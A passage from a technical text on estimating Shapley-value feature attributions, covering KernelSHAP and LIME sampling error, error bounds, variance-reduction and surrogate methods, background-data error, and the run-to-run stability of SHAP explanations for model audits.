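KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, samples coalitions without putting features in order. It treats the problem as a linear regression. The explainer fits an additive function u(S), made of a constant plus one coefficient βᵢ for each feature in S, by minimizing

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\,\bigl(v(S)-u(S)\bigr)^2$$

under the condition that u equals v for the empty and the full coalition. The fraction gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a theorem from 1988 by which the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the sum covers every coalition. This holds even when the additive function fits the model badly.

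In the three-feature game, the six coalitions in the sum all have the same weight. The best fit has the correct coefficients, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, but its predictions are off by 0.3 for four of the six coalitions, such as feature 1 alone, where it predicts 0.3 and the actual output is 0. These errors cancel out over all six coalitions, but usually not in a random sample.

Suppose the explainer draws only two coalitions, feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone. Both outputs are 0, so both coefficients are 0, and feature 3 gets the entire 0.7. If it instead draws features 1 and 3 together and features 2 and 3 together, feature 3 gets −0.5. So a feature that permutation sampling scores exactly can have a noisy score under KernelSHAP, because the regression passes errors from one feature to another. With 200 random coalitions, about as many as 100 orders require in this game, counting repeats, the standard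 error is about 0.027 for feature 1 and 0.017 for feature 3, compared with 0.03 and 0 for permutation sampling.

In realistic models, regression is usually more accurate than permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues compared permutation sampling with LeverageSHAP, a refined version of KernelSHAP, on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features and equal budgets. On every task, the mean squared error of permutation sampling was 3 to 16 times that of LeverageSHAP, so its typical error was about two to four times as large.

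### Standard errors for KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling produces a list of independent contributions for each feature, and their spread gives the standard error. KernelSHAP produces only one set of coefficients, so Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split the sample into smaller batches and run a separate regression on each. They assume, based on their experiments, that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions. Suppose ten batches of 200 coalitions give scores for one feature with a standard deviation of 0.04. The regression on all 2,000 coalitions then has a standard error of about 0.04 × √(200/2,000) = 0.013. *SHAP@k* (2023) points out that the resulting confidence interval has the same form as the one for permutation sampling.

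These intervals are useful only if bias is small. KernelSHAP may be slightly biased because it computes two parts of its regression formula from the same random coalitions and then combines them. So Covert and Lee built a version with no bias and a simple variance formula. In 250 runs on a census prediction, almost all of the original version's error was variance. On four datasets, the unbiased version needed 24 to about 1,300 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, so they recommend the original. They also sped up both versions by drawing coalitions in complementary pairs.

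Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small share, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This works for a chart of the main features but can be too loose for a claim that a feature has no effect. If scores run from −0.8 to 1.2, a 1% threshold allows a standard error of up to 0.02, which is too large for an auditor with a tolerance of 0.01.

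Two default settings in the SHAP library are also worth checking. According to its documentation, KernelSHAP by default draws 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature. For 30 features, that is 2,108 of about a billion possible coalitions. Since version 0.47, it also selects only the top ten features for the regression by default. In a model with 30 features, a score of exactly zero for sex may therefore mean only that sex was not in the top ten. Fixing the random seed may not make a run repeatable. Hwang and colleagues report that the seed setting did not control all the randomness when KernelSHAP sampled its coalitions.

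### LIME's random perturbations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a simple model to random samples. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes how LIME draws many random points around the input, runs the model being explained on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients, sometimes multiplied by the feature values, are the scores. They estimate what unlimited points would give, which generally differs from Shapley values.

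For the toy lender's applicant, with an income rating of 1 and a savings rating of 3, income is the lower rating at every nearby point. A linear model fits these points perfectly, with coefficients of 1 for income and 0 for savings and no sampling noise. If the points spread so widely that savings are sometimes lower, the fit is imperfect and each new set of points gives slightly different coefficients. A wider spread also changes the coefficients being estimated, so an audit should state the spread.

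Goldwasser and Hooker calculate standard errors for LIME with the usual regression formulas, which assume that the residuals behave like random, normally distributed noise. But when LIME approximates a fixed model, the residuals come from the model's nonlinearity and may be much larger on one side of the input than on the other. Repeating the fit with newly sampled points takes little computation and checks whether the formulas give accurate standard errors.

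### How many orders are enough?

Suppose an auditor wants scores that are within 0.01 of their targets with 95% probability. The model's output is a probability, so every contribution lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random numbers, gives a number of orders that is sufficient whatever the distribution of the contributions:

$$M\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

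Here r is the range of possible contributions, ε the permitted error, d the number of features and δ the permitted chance that at least one score is off by more than ε. With r = 2, ε = 0.01, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the auditor needs to sample about 120,000 feature orders.

The alternative is to assume that the average of many contributions follows a bell curve. A single feature whose contributions have a standard deviation σ then needs (1.96σ/ε)² orders. If σ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, that is about 96 orders.

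Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, also consider Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known variance and requires σ²/(δε²) orders. The results for the same permitted error are:

| Calculation | What the auditor has to know | Orders for one feature | Orders for ten features at once |
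|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Range of contributions, here 2 | 74,000 | 120,000 |
| Chebyshev | Standard deviation, here 0.05 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Normal approximation | Standard deviation, here 0.05 | 96 | 197 |

The first and last calculations in the example, 120,000 and 96, differ by a factor of about 1,250. Most of this comes from the spread of the contributions. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even when every contribution is either −1 or 1, with a standard deviation of 1. That is 20 times the 0.05 assumed in the last calculation, and the number of orders needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, which accounts for a factor of 400. The remaining factor of about three comes from covering ten features at once and not relying on the bell curve.

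Hoeffding's inequality suits an auditor who has to fix the sample size before seeing any contributions, or who needs a guarantee that a hostile party cannot dispute. With ten features, there is no reason to draw 120,000 orders, because evaluating all 1,024 coalitions gives the exact answer. The guarantee is more useful with many features, because the number of orders it requires grows only with the logarithm of d. With a hundred features, it requires about 166,000 orders, although each order takes about ten times as many model calls as with ten features.

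The normal approximation suits a routine audit when a pilot run of a few hundred orders has shown moderate contributions without extreme values. The auditor should use the pilot's standard deviation to plan the main run, then recalculate it from the main run's results.

A proven error bound can be weak at the sample sizes used in practice. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to choose which sentences a language model should read. They prove a Hoeffding-type bound on the sampling error, but for efficiency they draw only 50 orders for about ten sentences, and they recommend drawing more. With 50 orders and values between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees only that the sampling error is at most 0.49. The real errors are probably far smaller, but the theorem does not show that.

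### Rare, large contributions

The normal approximation becomes exact only as the number of orders grows without limit. Maleki and colleagues object that its error is unknown for a finite sample from an unknown distribution. Relying on the approximation is riskiest when a feature usually contributes nothing but occasionally contributes a lot.

Suppose an applicant's sex changes the output by 1, but only if two particular features are present and three others are absent. This happens in one order out of 60, so the Shapley value is about 0.017. In a fifth of runs with 96 sampled orders, none of the orders meets this condition. Every contribution recorded for sex is then 0, the estimated standard error is 0, and the confidence interval is a single point at 0. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.01 would conclude that sex has a negligible effect.

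The true standard deviation here is 0.13, so the formula requires about 630 orders, but the auditor can't learn this from a sample that contains only zeros. Chebyshev's inequality fails in the same way if its variance is estimated from such a pilot. Hoeffding's inequality still holds because it uses the possible range instead of the observed spread. Maleki and colleagues prove another bound for contributions that are large relative to the Shapley value, but it contains unspecified constants, so an auditor can't calculate a sample size from it.

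An auditor should treat a tiny standard error as a warning when the range is wide and nearly all the recorded contributions are zero. The auditor can then enumerate the coalitions or deliberately test the combinations in which the feature might matter.

### The error from the background sample

So far the background data have been fixed. If the target refers to all training data and the explainer uses a sample of B rows, the sample adds an error of its own. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make this error easy to calculate. They prove that when the explainer fills in absent features from background rows, without regard to the present ones, the score is the average of the Shapley values that each row would give as the only baseline. Let σ_b² be the variance of those values from row to row, and σ_o² the variance of a contribution from order to order once the explainer has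 averaged over its rows. With B random rows and M random orders, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_o^2}{M}$$

For KernelSHAP, the variance of the regression takes the place of the second term. More orders or coalitions shrink only that term.

An audit might use 100 rows and 100 feature orders, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between rows and 0.05 between orders. Counting only the variation between orders gives a standard error of 0.005 and an interval of about ±0.01. The correct standard error also includes the variation between rows. It is √(0.0001 + 0.000025) = 0.011, which gives an interval of about ±0.022. Unlimited orders would only narrow the interval to ±0.020. To reach ±0.01, the auditor would need at least 384 rows.

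The same limit applies to software that advertises exact values. With default settings, the R package *kernelshap* returns exact scores for up to eight features, but they are exact only for the 200 background rows it selects.

Merrick and Taly show how large this error can be in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from five features. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day scored −10 with 100 reference rows, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. Five features have only 32 coalitions, so sampling more of them could not have reduced the error.

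A feature's average score can be small, with a narrow interval around it, even when its scores against individual reference rows are large. In the bike model, the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature against more than 60% of the reference rows, but its positive and negative scores largely cancelled in the average. An auditor who wants to show that a protected attribute has no effect should therefore look at the spread of scores between rows as well as the average.

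Background rows can also produce rare, large contributions. In Merrick and Taly's income model, the score for one person's lack of capital gains averaged −0.70 in comparison with a cluster of 4.4% of the background rows, and was within 0.01 of zero for the other clusters. A random sample of 20 rows would miss that cluster 41% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues measured how the error shrinks as the background sample grows. They trained a neural network to predict deaths from intensive-care records and drew 100 background samples of each size. When the sample size rose from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the scores' absolute values fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature, with a median of 13. The formula predicts a factor of 10 for the background term, but the match need not be exact because the study used a faster, approximate explainer for neural networks.

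### Drawing rows and orders together

Merrick and Taly also offer a way to measure both errors at once. The explainer repeatedly draws a background row and a feature order together and records each feature's contribution for that pair. With N independent pairs, the standard deviation of a feature's contributions divided by √N gives a standard error that includes both sources of noise. If the explainer uses several orders for each row, the auditor averages the contributions within each row before calculating the standard error, as with path points that share a baseline.

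As with baselines and path points, this usually makes better use of the same number of model calls. With 20 features, 100 orders and 100 shared rows took about 190,000 calls and gave a standard error of 0.011 in the example above. One pair takes 21 calls, so 190,000 calls cover about 9,000 pairs. A single row gives noisier contributions than an average over 100 rows, so suppose the standard deviation between orders rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The standard error is then √(0.01 + 0.01)/√9,000, or about 0.0015, less than a seventh of the earlier figure.

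Covert and Lee apply the same idea to scores that describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Their explainer draws a new data point with each coalition instead of averaging over the dataset. In their tests, the versions that computed the full average for each coalition were too slow to run to convergence.

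## Variance reduction and what it saves

A variance-reduction technique changes how an explainer draws or combines its samples so that the same number of model calls gives a smaller standard error. A technique that cuts the variance to a quarter needs only a quarter of the draws to reach the same standard error. Each technique relies on some regularity in the model's output, and if that regularity is missing, the technique saves nothing and can add noise.

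### Pairing each order with its reverse

Paired sampling, also called antithetic sampling, follows every random feature order with the same order reversed. In the earlier game where features 1 and 2 together are worth 0.6, feature 1 contributes 0.6 if it comes after feature 2 and 0 if it comes before. Reversing the order swaps the two cases, so every pair averages 0.3, which is the exact score. Sampling 100 orders independently would leave a standard error of 0.03.

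Jansma gives the general rule. Let σ² be the variance of a feature's contribution across orders, and γ the covariance between its contribution in an order and in the reversed order. With K pairs, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma^2+\gamma}{2K}$$

With 2K independent orders, the variance would be σ²/(2K). Pairing therefore helps only if γ is negative, meaning that a high contribution in one order tends to go with a low one in the reverse order. In the game above, γ is −σ², so the paired estimate has zero variance.

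Now suppose the output rises by 1 only when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present. Feature 1 contributes 1 if it comes last of the three, which happens in a third of orders, so σ² is 2/9. Feature 1 cannot come last of the three in both an order and its reverse, so γ is −1/9 and pairing halves the variance.

Pairing can also increase the variance. Suppose the output is 1 when feature 1 is present together with exactly one of features 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then contributes 1 only if it comes between the other two, and reversing the order doesn't change whether it does. The second order in each pair therefore repeats the first result, and the variance is twice that of the same number of independent orders. For features 2 and 3, pairing lowers the variance by about 6%, so it can make some scores in an explanation more precise and others less.

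### Why pairing works

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues explain these differences by splitting the model's output into an odd and an even part. If Sᶜ stands for all the features outside coalition S, the parts are

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part of the value function, which changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement. In the Shapley formula, a coalition that contains feature i and its complement, which does not, have weights of equal size and opposite sign. The even part has the same value for both, so its contributions cancel.

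Reversing an order moves the features before i to after it, and vice versa. If P is the set of features before i in the original order, the average of i's two contributions is v_odd(P ∪ {i}) − v_odd(P). This average measures the feature's contribution to the odd part and removes all noise from the even part. *Adalina* (2026) likewise describes paired sampling as estimating half the difference between a game and its complement.

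For the interaction worth 0.6, the odd part is 0.3 with both features present, 0 with one and −0.3 with neither. Each feature adds 0.3 to the odd part in every order, so all the noise came from the even part. In the game where pairing backfires, adding feature 1 never changes the even part. Pairing therefore removes no noise for that feature and halves the number of independent draws.

With 10,000 orders, the worst error for any of the 14 factors in Jansma's climate model was typically 0.25 degree-years when the orders were independent and 0.039 when they were in reversed pairs. Independent sampling would need about 42 times as many orders to match the paired result. With only 50 orders in reversed pairs, the worst error was 0.52 degree-years after 546 model runs, which is precise enough for most of the smaller factors too.

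Pairing each order with its reverse barely reduces the variance when an effect is rare. If an applicant's sex matters in one order out of 60, as in the earlier example, pairing lowers the variance by less than 2%, and about a fifth of runs with 96 orders still miss the effect entirely.

KernelSHAP can also use pairs, by evaluating the complement of every sampled coalition. In the three-feature game, where feature 3 adds another 0.1, the regression gave feature 3 the entire 0.7 when the sample contained only feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone. Adding the two complements gives the exact scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. It therefore accounts for two-way interactions without having to fit those terms, and noise remains only if the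 model has interactions among three or more features.

To find out whether two features interact, an auditor needs the even part instead. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) estimates pairwise interactions, averaged evenly over all coalitions, from a balanced set of inputs and their reversals. Adding the two outputs of each pair cancels every separate feature effect, and subtracting them cancels the pairwise interactions. An explainer that stores both outputs can therefore use the same model calls to estimate separate effects or pairwise interactions.

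### Spreading draws over coalition sizes

In a random order, a feature is equally likely to join at any position, so its Shapley value is the average of its mean contributions at each position. Stratified sampling fixes the number of draws at each position, which removes the variance between positions but not the variance within them.

In the three-feature game, feature 1's average contribution is 0 when it joins first, 0.3 when it joins second and 0.6 when it joins third. The variance between these means is 0.06, out of a total variance of 0.09, so stratifying by position removes two thirds of the variance. With 20 features and the same interaction, it would remove only about 37%, because position is a weaker predictor of whether feature 2 is already present. In the game where pairing doubled feature 1's variance, stratification removes all the variance, because feature 1's contribution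 depends only on its position.

An explainer can stratify all features at once by rotating each order. For example, the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 put every feature in every position once. The explainer can also draw more samples at the coalition sizes where contributions vary most, but a pilot run has to find those sizes first. If the pilot misses a rare effect, this rule will assign few draws to the coalitions where the effect appears.

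Sampling without replacement avoids evaluating the same coalition twice. When an explainer draws n of N coalitions at random, this multiplies the variance by about 1 − n/N compared with sampling with replacement. With ten features, evaluating half of the coalitions this way halves the variance. With 30 features, there are about a billion coalitions, so drawing 2,108 of them without replacement barely reduces the variance.

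KernelSHAP wastes more draws than these figures suggest, because it strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features and 400 draws, about 129 would fall on the 32 coalitions that contain one feature or all but one, so most of those draws would be repeats. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance and draws without repeats within each size. The regression then divides each coalition's weight by its chance of selection. The scores were about as precise as those from *shapr*, an R package that uses an improved version of sampling with repeats. The method's main advantage is in estimating the error.

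Leverage-score sampling changes how often the explainer draws coalitions of each size. A leverage score measures how strongly one coalition can influence a regression. For KernelSHAP's regression, sampling by leverage scores means drawing every size equally often. With 30 features, coalitions of size 1 or 29 make up 26% of KernelSHAP's draws, compared with 7% under leverage-score sampling. The regression weights compensate for this difference, so both methods estimate the same attribution scores.

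Musco and Witter introduced LeverageSHAP and proved that the number of coalitions it needs for an almost optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The theorem contains an unspecified constant and covers the fit as a whole, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate an interval for one feature. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) tested LeverageSHAP on eight datasets with 40 coalitions per feature. Its average squared error was about half that of KernelSHAP, though it was slightly higher on a forest-fire dataset.

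### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity with a known exact value that tends to err in the same direction as the first. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, approximate the model near the input with a simple formula built from its derivatives. They estimate scores for the model and for the approximation from the same coalitions, and correct the first by the error in the second:

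$$\tilde\phi_i=\hat\phi_i^{\text{model}}-c\,\bigl(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}}-\phi_i^{\text{approx}}\bigr)$$

Suppose a run estimates a score of 0.33 for the model and 0.23 for the approximation. The approximation's exact score is 0.20, so the sampled coalitions pushed its estimate up by 0.03. With c = 1, the model's corrected score is 0.33 − 0.03 = 0.30. The best choice of c multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

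Goldwasser and Hooker repeated each estimate 50 times for 40 inputs per dataset. With KernelSHAP and absent features filled in independently, they found these reductions in variance:

| Data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94% | 80% | 14% |
| Breast cancer | 87% | 86% | 14% |
| Bank marketing | 84% | 25% | 4% |
| Census income | 3% | −1% | 7% |
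| Simulated | 24% | 22% | 37% |

A 94% reduction in variance means the explainer needs about a seventeenth as many coalitions. The method works best for smooth models, whose derivatives at the input help predict outputs further away. A random forest's output moves in steps, so the method has to replace derivatives with differences over large changes in each feature. Filling in absent features conditional on the present ones raised the reduction for the neural network on census data to 51%, but it also changes the quantity being estimated.

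The table covers only the five features with the largest scores for each input, so it provides little information about a protected attribute with a score near zero. Goldwasser and Hooker plotted every feature for logistic regression on the German credit data, and the variance fell by roughly 80–95% on average. An auditor can estimate ρ from the run itself instead of relying on such figures. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, the reduction predicted from this estimate closely matched the actual reduction.

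The coefficient c comes from the same random sample as the scores, which could introduce a small bias. Goldwasser and Hooker looked for bias by comparing the sum of the scores with the known total and found none. Like any completeness check, this comparison would miss errors that cancel across features.

### Surrogate models

Surrogate methods learn an approximation from the sampled coalitions themselves. KernelSHAP does this with an additive function, and PolySHAP adds terms for groups of features. Each group's term counts only when all its features are present, and the explainer divides its coefficient equally among them. In the three-feature game, the fitted terms are 0.6 for features 1 and 2 together and 0.1 for feature 3, so the scores are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

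The number of terms limits PolySHAP, because the regression needs more coalitions than terms, and thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Paired KernelSHAP already covers pairs, so PolySHAP improves on it only when it includes triples. In the PolySHAP experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues could include only a small share of the triples for models with 60 or more features, and the gains were modest.

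RegressionMSR, from Witter and colleagues, can use an ensemble of decision trees as the surrogate, because there are fast exact algorithms for the Shapley values of trees. If f is the surrogate, then

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

The explainer computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from sampled coalitions, so only the second term is noisy, and it is small if the surrogate fits well. With 40 coalitions per feature, the average squared error was 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. With very few coalitions, the surrogate's trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP does better.

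The correction removes bias only if the explainer estimates it from coalitions that the surrogate was not trained on. Trees fit their training data too closely, so their errors on that data are too small and the correction falls short. Witter and colleagues solve this with cross-fitting. They split the coalitions into ten parts, train ten surrogates on nine parts each, correct each one on the part left out, and average the results. With trees, using all coalitions for both training and correction was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large.

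OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and fits an ensemble of trees to find the strongest interactions. It then runs a regression on only the interactions that belong to the odd part, with about one term for every ten coalitions. With 10,000 coalitions, its squared error was at least six times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every task shown, and up to 62 times lower. Using one term for every two coalitions caused overfitting and lost part of this gain. If the budget is below ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP returns the trees' Shapley values without a correction, and these can be biased.

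### How many model calls OddSHAP saves

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks, with 30 predictions per task and a budget of roughly 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths. These are comparable only within a row, because the models' outputs have different scales.

| Task (features) | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP | Most accurate method |
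|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 620 | 77 | 31 | 46 | RegressionMSR |
| Estate prices (15) | 5,300 | 340 | 13 | 0.51 | PolySHAP, 0.32 |
| Images (16) | 120 | 35 | 10 | 13 | RegressionMSR |
| Cancer (30) | 110 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 | Factorial design, 0.64 |
| Synthetic IL60 (60) | 130 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.6 | OddSHAP |
| Synthetic CG60 (60) | 140 | 25 | 76 | 6.2 | OddSHAP |
| NHANES health data (79) | 3,500 | 620 | 240 | 58 | OddSHAP |
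| Crime (101) | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 | OddSHAP |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but other methods do better on four of the eight tasks. On the cancer data, RegressionMSR does worse than plain permutation sampling, and a factorial design does best. This design uses a predetermined set of coalitions and gives accurate scores if interactions among five or more features are negligible. They are negligible in the tree-based cancer model but not in the neural network for film reviews, where the design's error is 1,600 millionths, more than twice that of permutation sampling.

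For NHANES, the mean squared errors are 0.0035 for permutation sampling, 0.00062 for LeverageSHAP and 0.000058 for OddSHAP. The budget was 5,864 coalitions, and each took 50 model calls because the explainer averaged over 50 background rows. To convert the ratios into model calls, assume that squared error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of coalitions:

| Method | Error relative to OddSHAP | Coalitions for OddSHAP's accuracy | Model calls |
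|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1 | 5,864 | 293,000 |
| LeverageSHAP | 10.7 | 63,000 | 3.1 million |
| Permutation sampling | 60 | 354,000 | 18 million |

The assumption is sound for permutation sampling, which is unbiased and here samples only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions. For LeverageSHAP it is an approximation. The conversion doesn't work in reverse. OddSHAP could not match permutation sampling's original accuracy with a sixtieth of its own budget, because that would be 98 coalitions for 79 features, far too few for its regression.

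The surrogate methods also take computing time of their own. The time for OddSHAP's regression grows with the cube of the budget. OddSHAP kept its advantage in simulations with a model that takes a millisecond per coalition, but the simpler methods may take less computing time when the model is very fast.

### Compressing the background data

None of these techniques reduces the error from randomly sampling background rows. In the earlier example with 100 rows and 100 feature orders, reducing the variance between feature orders by a factor of 60 would lower the standard error only from 0.011 to 0.010.

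Compression replaces the background data with a smaller set chosen to resemble it. The popular version groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre, weighted by the group's size. This works if the model's output is nearly linear within each group, because the output at the centre is then close to the group's average output.

Replacing the background rows with their centre can fail for the toy lender, which scores applicants by the lower of two ratings, income and savings. Suppose the applicant has ratings (1, 3) and the background rows are (0, 0) and (2, 4). Averaged over the two rows, the Shapley values are −0.25 for income and 0.25 for savings. With the centre, (1, 2), as the single baseline, both are 0. Both pairs of scores pass the completeness check, because each pair sums to 0 and the applicant's output equals the average background output. An auditor using the centre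 would conclude that neither rating had any effect.

Another approach is to select real rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) draws on kernel thinning, which picks a subset of rows on which a wide range of smooth functions have nearly the same averages as on the full data. A simpler option is stratified sampling, which draws rows from every group and weights them by group size. In Merrick and Taly's income model, a random sample of 20 rows missed an influential group 41% of the time. A stratified sample would always include that group if the auditor's grouping separates its rows from the rest.

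Agreement between reruns is no evidence of accuracy here, because every run has the same compression error. An auditor can measure that error by recomputing the scores for a few applicants with a much larger random background. If the scores differ by more than the noise in the larger run, the compression has changed the quantity being estimated.

### Getting the error bars right

The standard error formula for independent draws does not apply when an explainer links its draws. When each order is paired with its reverse, the auditor should average each pair, take the standard deviation of the pair averages, and divide it by the square root of the number of pairs. The same method applies to rotated orders, with each set of rotations averaged instead of each pair.

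Ignoring the pairs can make the standard error too large or too small. For the interaction worth 0.6, treating 50 pairs as 100 independent orders gives a standard error of 0.03 when the true one is 0. In the game where pairing increases the variance, the same mistake gives 0.047 when the true standard error is 0.067, so the interval is too narrow.

For KernelSHAP, the batch method from Covert and Lee still works if both members of each pair stay in the same batch, but the batches must not be too small. Goldwasser and Hooker split 1,000 coalitions into 20 groups of 50 and occasionally got variance estimates that were wildly wrong. They preferred either a bootstrap, which refits the regression on coalitions redrawn from the sample, or a formula based on the noise in each coalition's output.

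That formula leaves out the noise from the choice of coalitions, on the grounds that KernelSHAP has little bias. This reasoning is doubtful, since an unbiased method can still vary a lot between runs. In the three-feature game with one fixed baseline, each coalition's output is an exact number, so the formula would give a standard error of 0. The true standard error for feature 1 is about 0.027 with 200 independently drawn coalitions. The formula agreed with the bootstrap in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, perhaps because they used only ten background draws per coalition and the noise from those draws dominated. An auditor who uses the same background rows for every coalition should not rely on the formula.

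When the explainer samples coalitions without replacement, the ordinary bootstrap can overstate the sampling noise. If the explainer has evaluated every coalition, the scores have no sampling noise, but redrawing coalitions with replacement still produces a spread. Aanes proposes a "Symmetric bootstrap" that corrects this by including each original coalition zero, one or two times in each redrawn sample. It omits, keeps or doubles complementary coalitions together. If the explainer evaluated 20 of the 40 coalitions of some size, each redrawn sample omits five of them, doubles five others and keeps ten once. If it evaluated all 40, each redrawn sample contains each exactly once, so the spread is zero.

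Aanes compared this method and an older one, the Doubled half bootstrap, with the actual spread over 300 runs on life-expectancy data. With five features and 14 sampled coalitions, the older method did poorly. On average, 50 of its 300 redrawn samples left the regression without a unique solution, compared with about 16 for the new method. The new method's standard errors were somewhat too small for some features. With 16 features and 400 coalitions, both methods matched the actual spread closely, while the bootstrap built into *shapr* gave values too small for most features. The comparison used only one dataset and linear models, and Aanes did not test how often the resulting intervals contain the target, so a few complete reruns are still a useful check.

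An auditor can't detect a surrogate's bias by rerunning the estimate, because the same kind of misfit may recur every time. Published benchmarks don't measure the bias for a particular case either, since their errors are averages over other models and inputs. On the crime data, LeverageSHAP's mean squared error was 0.75, although three quarters of the predictions had errors below 0.58. A few predictions must have had much larger errors, and an auditor can't tell from the average whether the error for a given applicant is also that large. The benchmark also used a fixed set of 50 background rows, so its errors don't include the noise from choosing those rows.

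An auditor can get a valid interval from almost any surrogate by splitting the budget. The explainer fits the surrogate on the first half of the coalitions and calculates its exact Shapley values. It then runs permutation sampling with fresh random orders on the difference between the model and the surrogate. The average contribution is an unbiased correction, and the spread of contributions across orders gives its standard error. Suppose the surrogate's score for sex is 0.004, and the correction is 0.003 with a standard error of 0.002. The corrected score is 0.007, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.011. The surrogate's score alone would have passed a tolerance of 0.01, but the interval includes values above it.

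## How much explanations of tabular models change between runs

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP scores change when the model and the person stay the same. They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 survey respondents in Virginia, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features). On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a plain neural network and an FT-Transformer (a transformer adapted to tables).

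In one experiment, the researchers kept the model fixed and ran KernelSHAP with five seeds, drawing 100 new background rows each time. In the other, they kept the explainer's seed fixed and retrained the model with five seeds. Five runs make ten pairs, and they compared the two explanations in each pair for every test case, so the 9,000 test borrowers in Give Me Some Credit give 90,000 comparisons per model. These comparisons all come from the same five seeds, so they are much weaker evidence than 90,000 independent comparisons would be.

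On three of the datasets, the explainer evaluated every coalition, so the noise came from the background rows. On German Credit, it sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, with a seed that does not control all the randomness, so the results there mix noise from the background rows with noise from sampling coalitions.

### Three measures of disagreement

The first measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of scores. It depends on the size of the changes, regardless of whether the ranking changes.

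Top-3 Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two top-three lists. Lists that share two features contain four different features between them, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Lists that share one feature have a distance of 0.8, and lists that share none have a distance of 1. The order of features within each list doesn't affect the distance.

Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings over their whole length. It takes the share of features they have in common in first place, in the first two places, in the first three, and so on, then averages these shares with more weight on the top of the ranking. With ten features, each share gets 90% of the weight of the one before. The researchers subtract the result from 1 to get a distance.

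To judge which distances are large, the researchers built random reference models. For Euclidean distance, the model randomly divides a total score of 0.4 among the features twice, giving 60–80% to the top third of the features on average. For rankings, the model draws two noisy copies of one shared ranking. Each pair of features that a copy orders differently from the shared ranking multiplies that copy's probability by a factor between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers calculated the typical distance for each setting and used the lowest as a threshold. They say that a comparison above the threshold "exceeds the baseline", which is unrelated to the baseline input of an attribution method.

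### What "exceeds the baseline" means

For the top three features on German Credit, the threshold is 0.298. The smallest nonzero distance is 0.5, so a comparison exceeds the threshold whenever at least one of the three features changes.

This does not show that the explanations disagree more than chance would predict. Under the ranking model's formula, two rankings drawn at its least noisy setting have different top threes about 57% of the time. If 30% of real comparisons exceed the baseline, the explainer is more consistent than the reference model. The thresholds are also not significance tests, as Hwang and colleagues point out.

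The Euclidean threshold is about 0.12 to 0.13, depending on the number of features, and is hard to exceed. If the absolute values of a person's scores add up to 0.05 in both runs, the two explanations can be at most 0.1 apart, even if every feature changes rank. A low exceedance rate is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is stable.

### Stable magnitudes, unstable rankings

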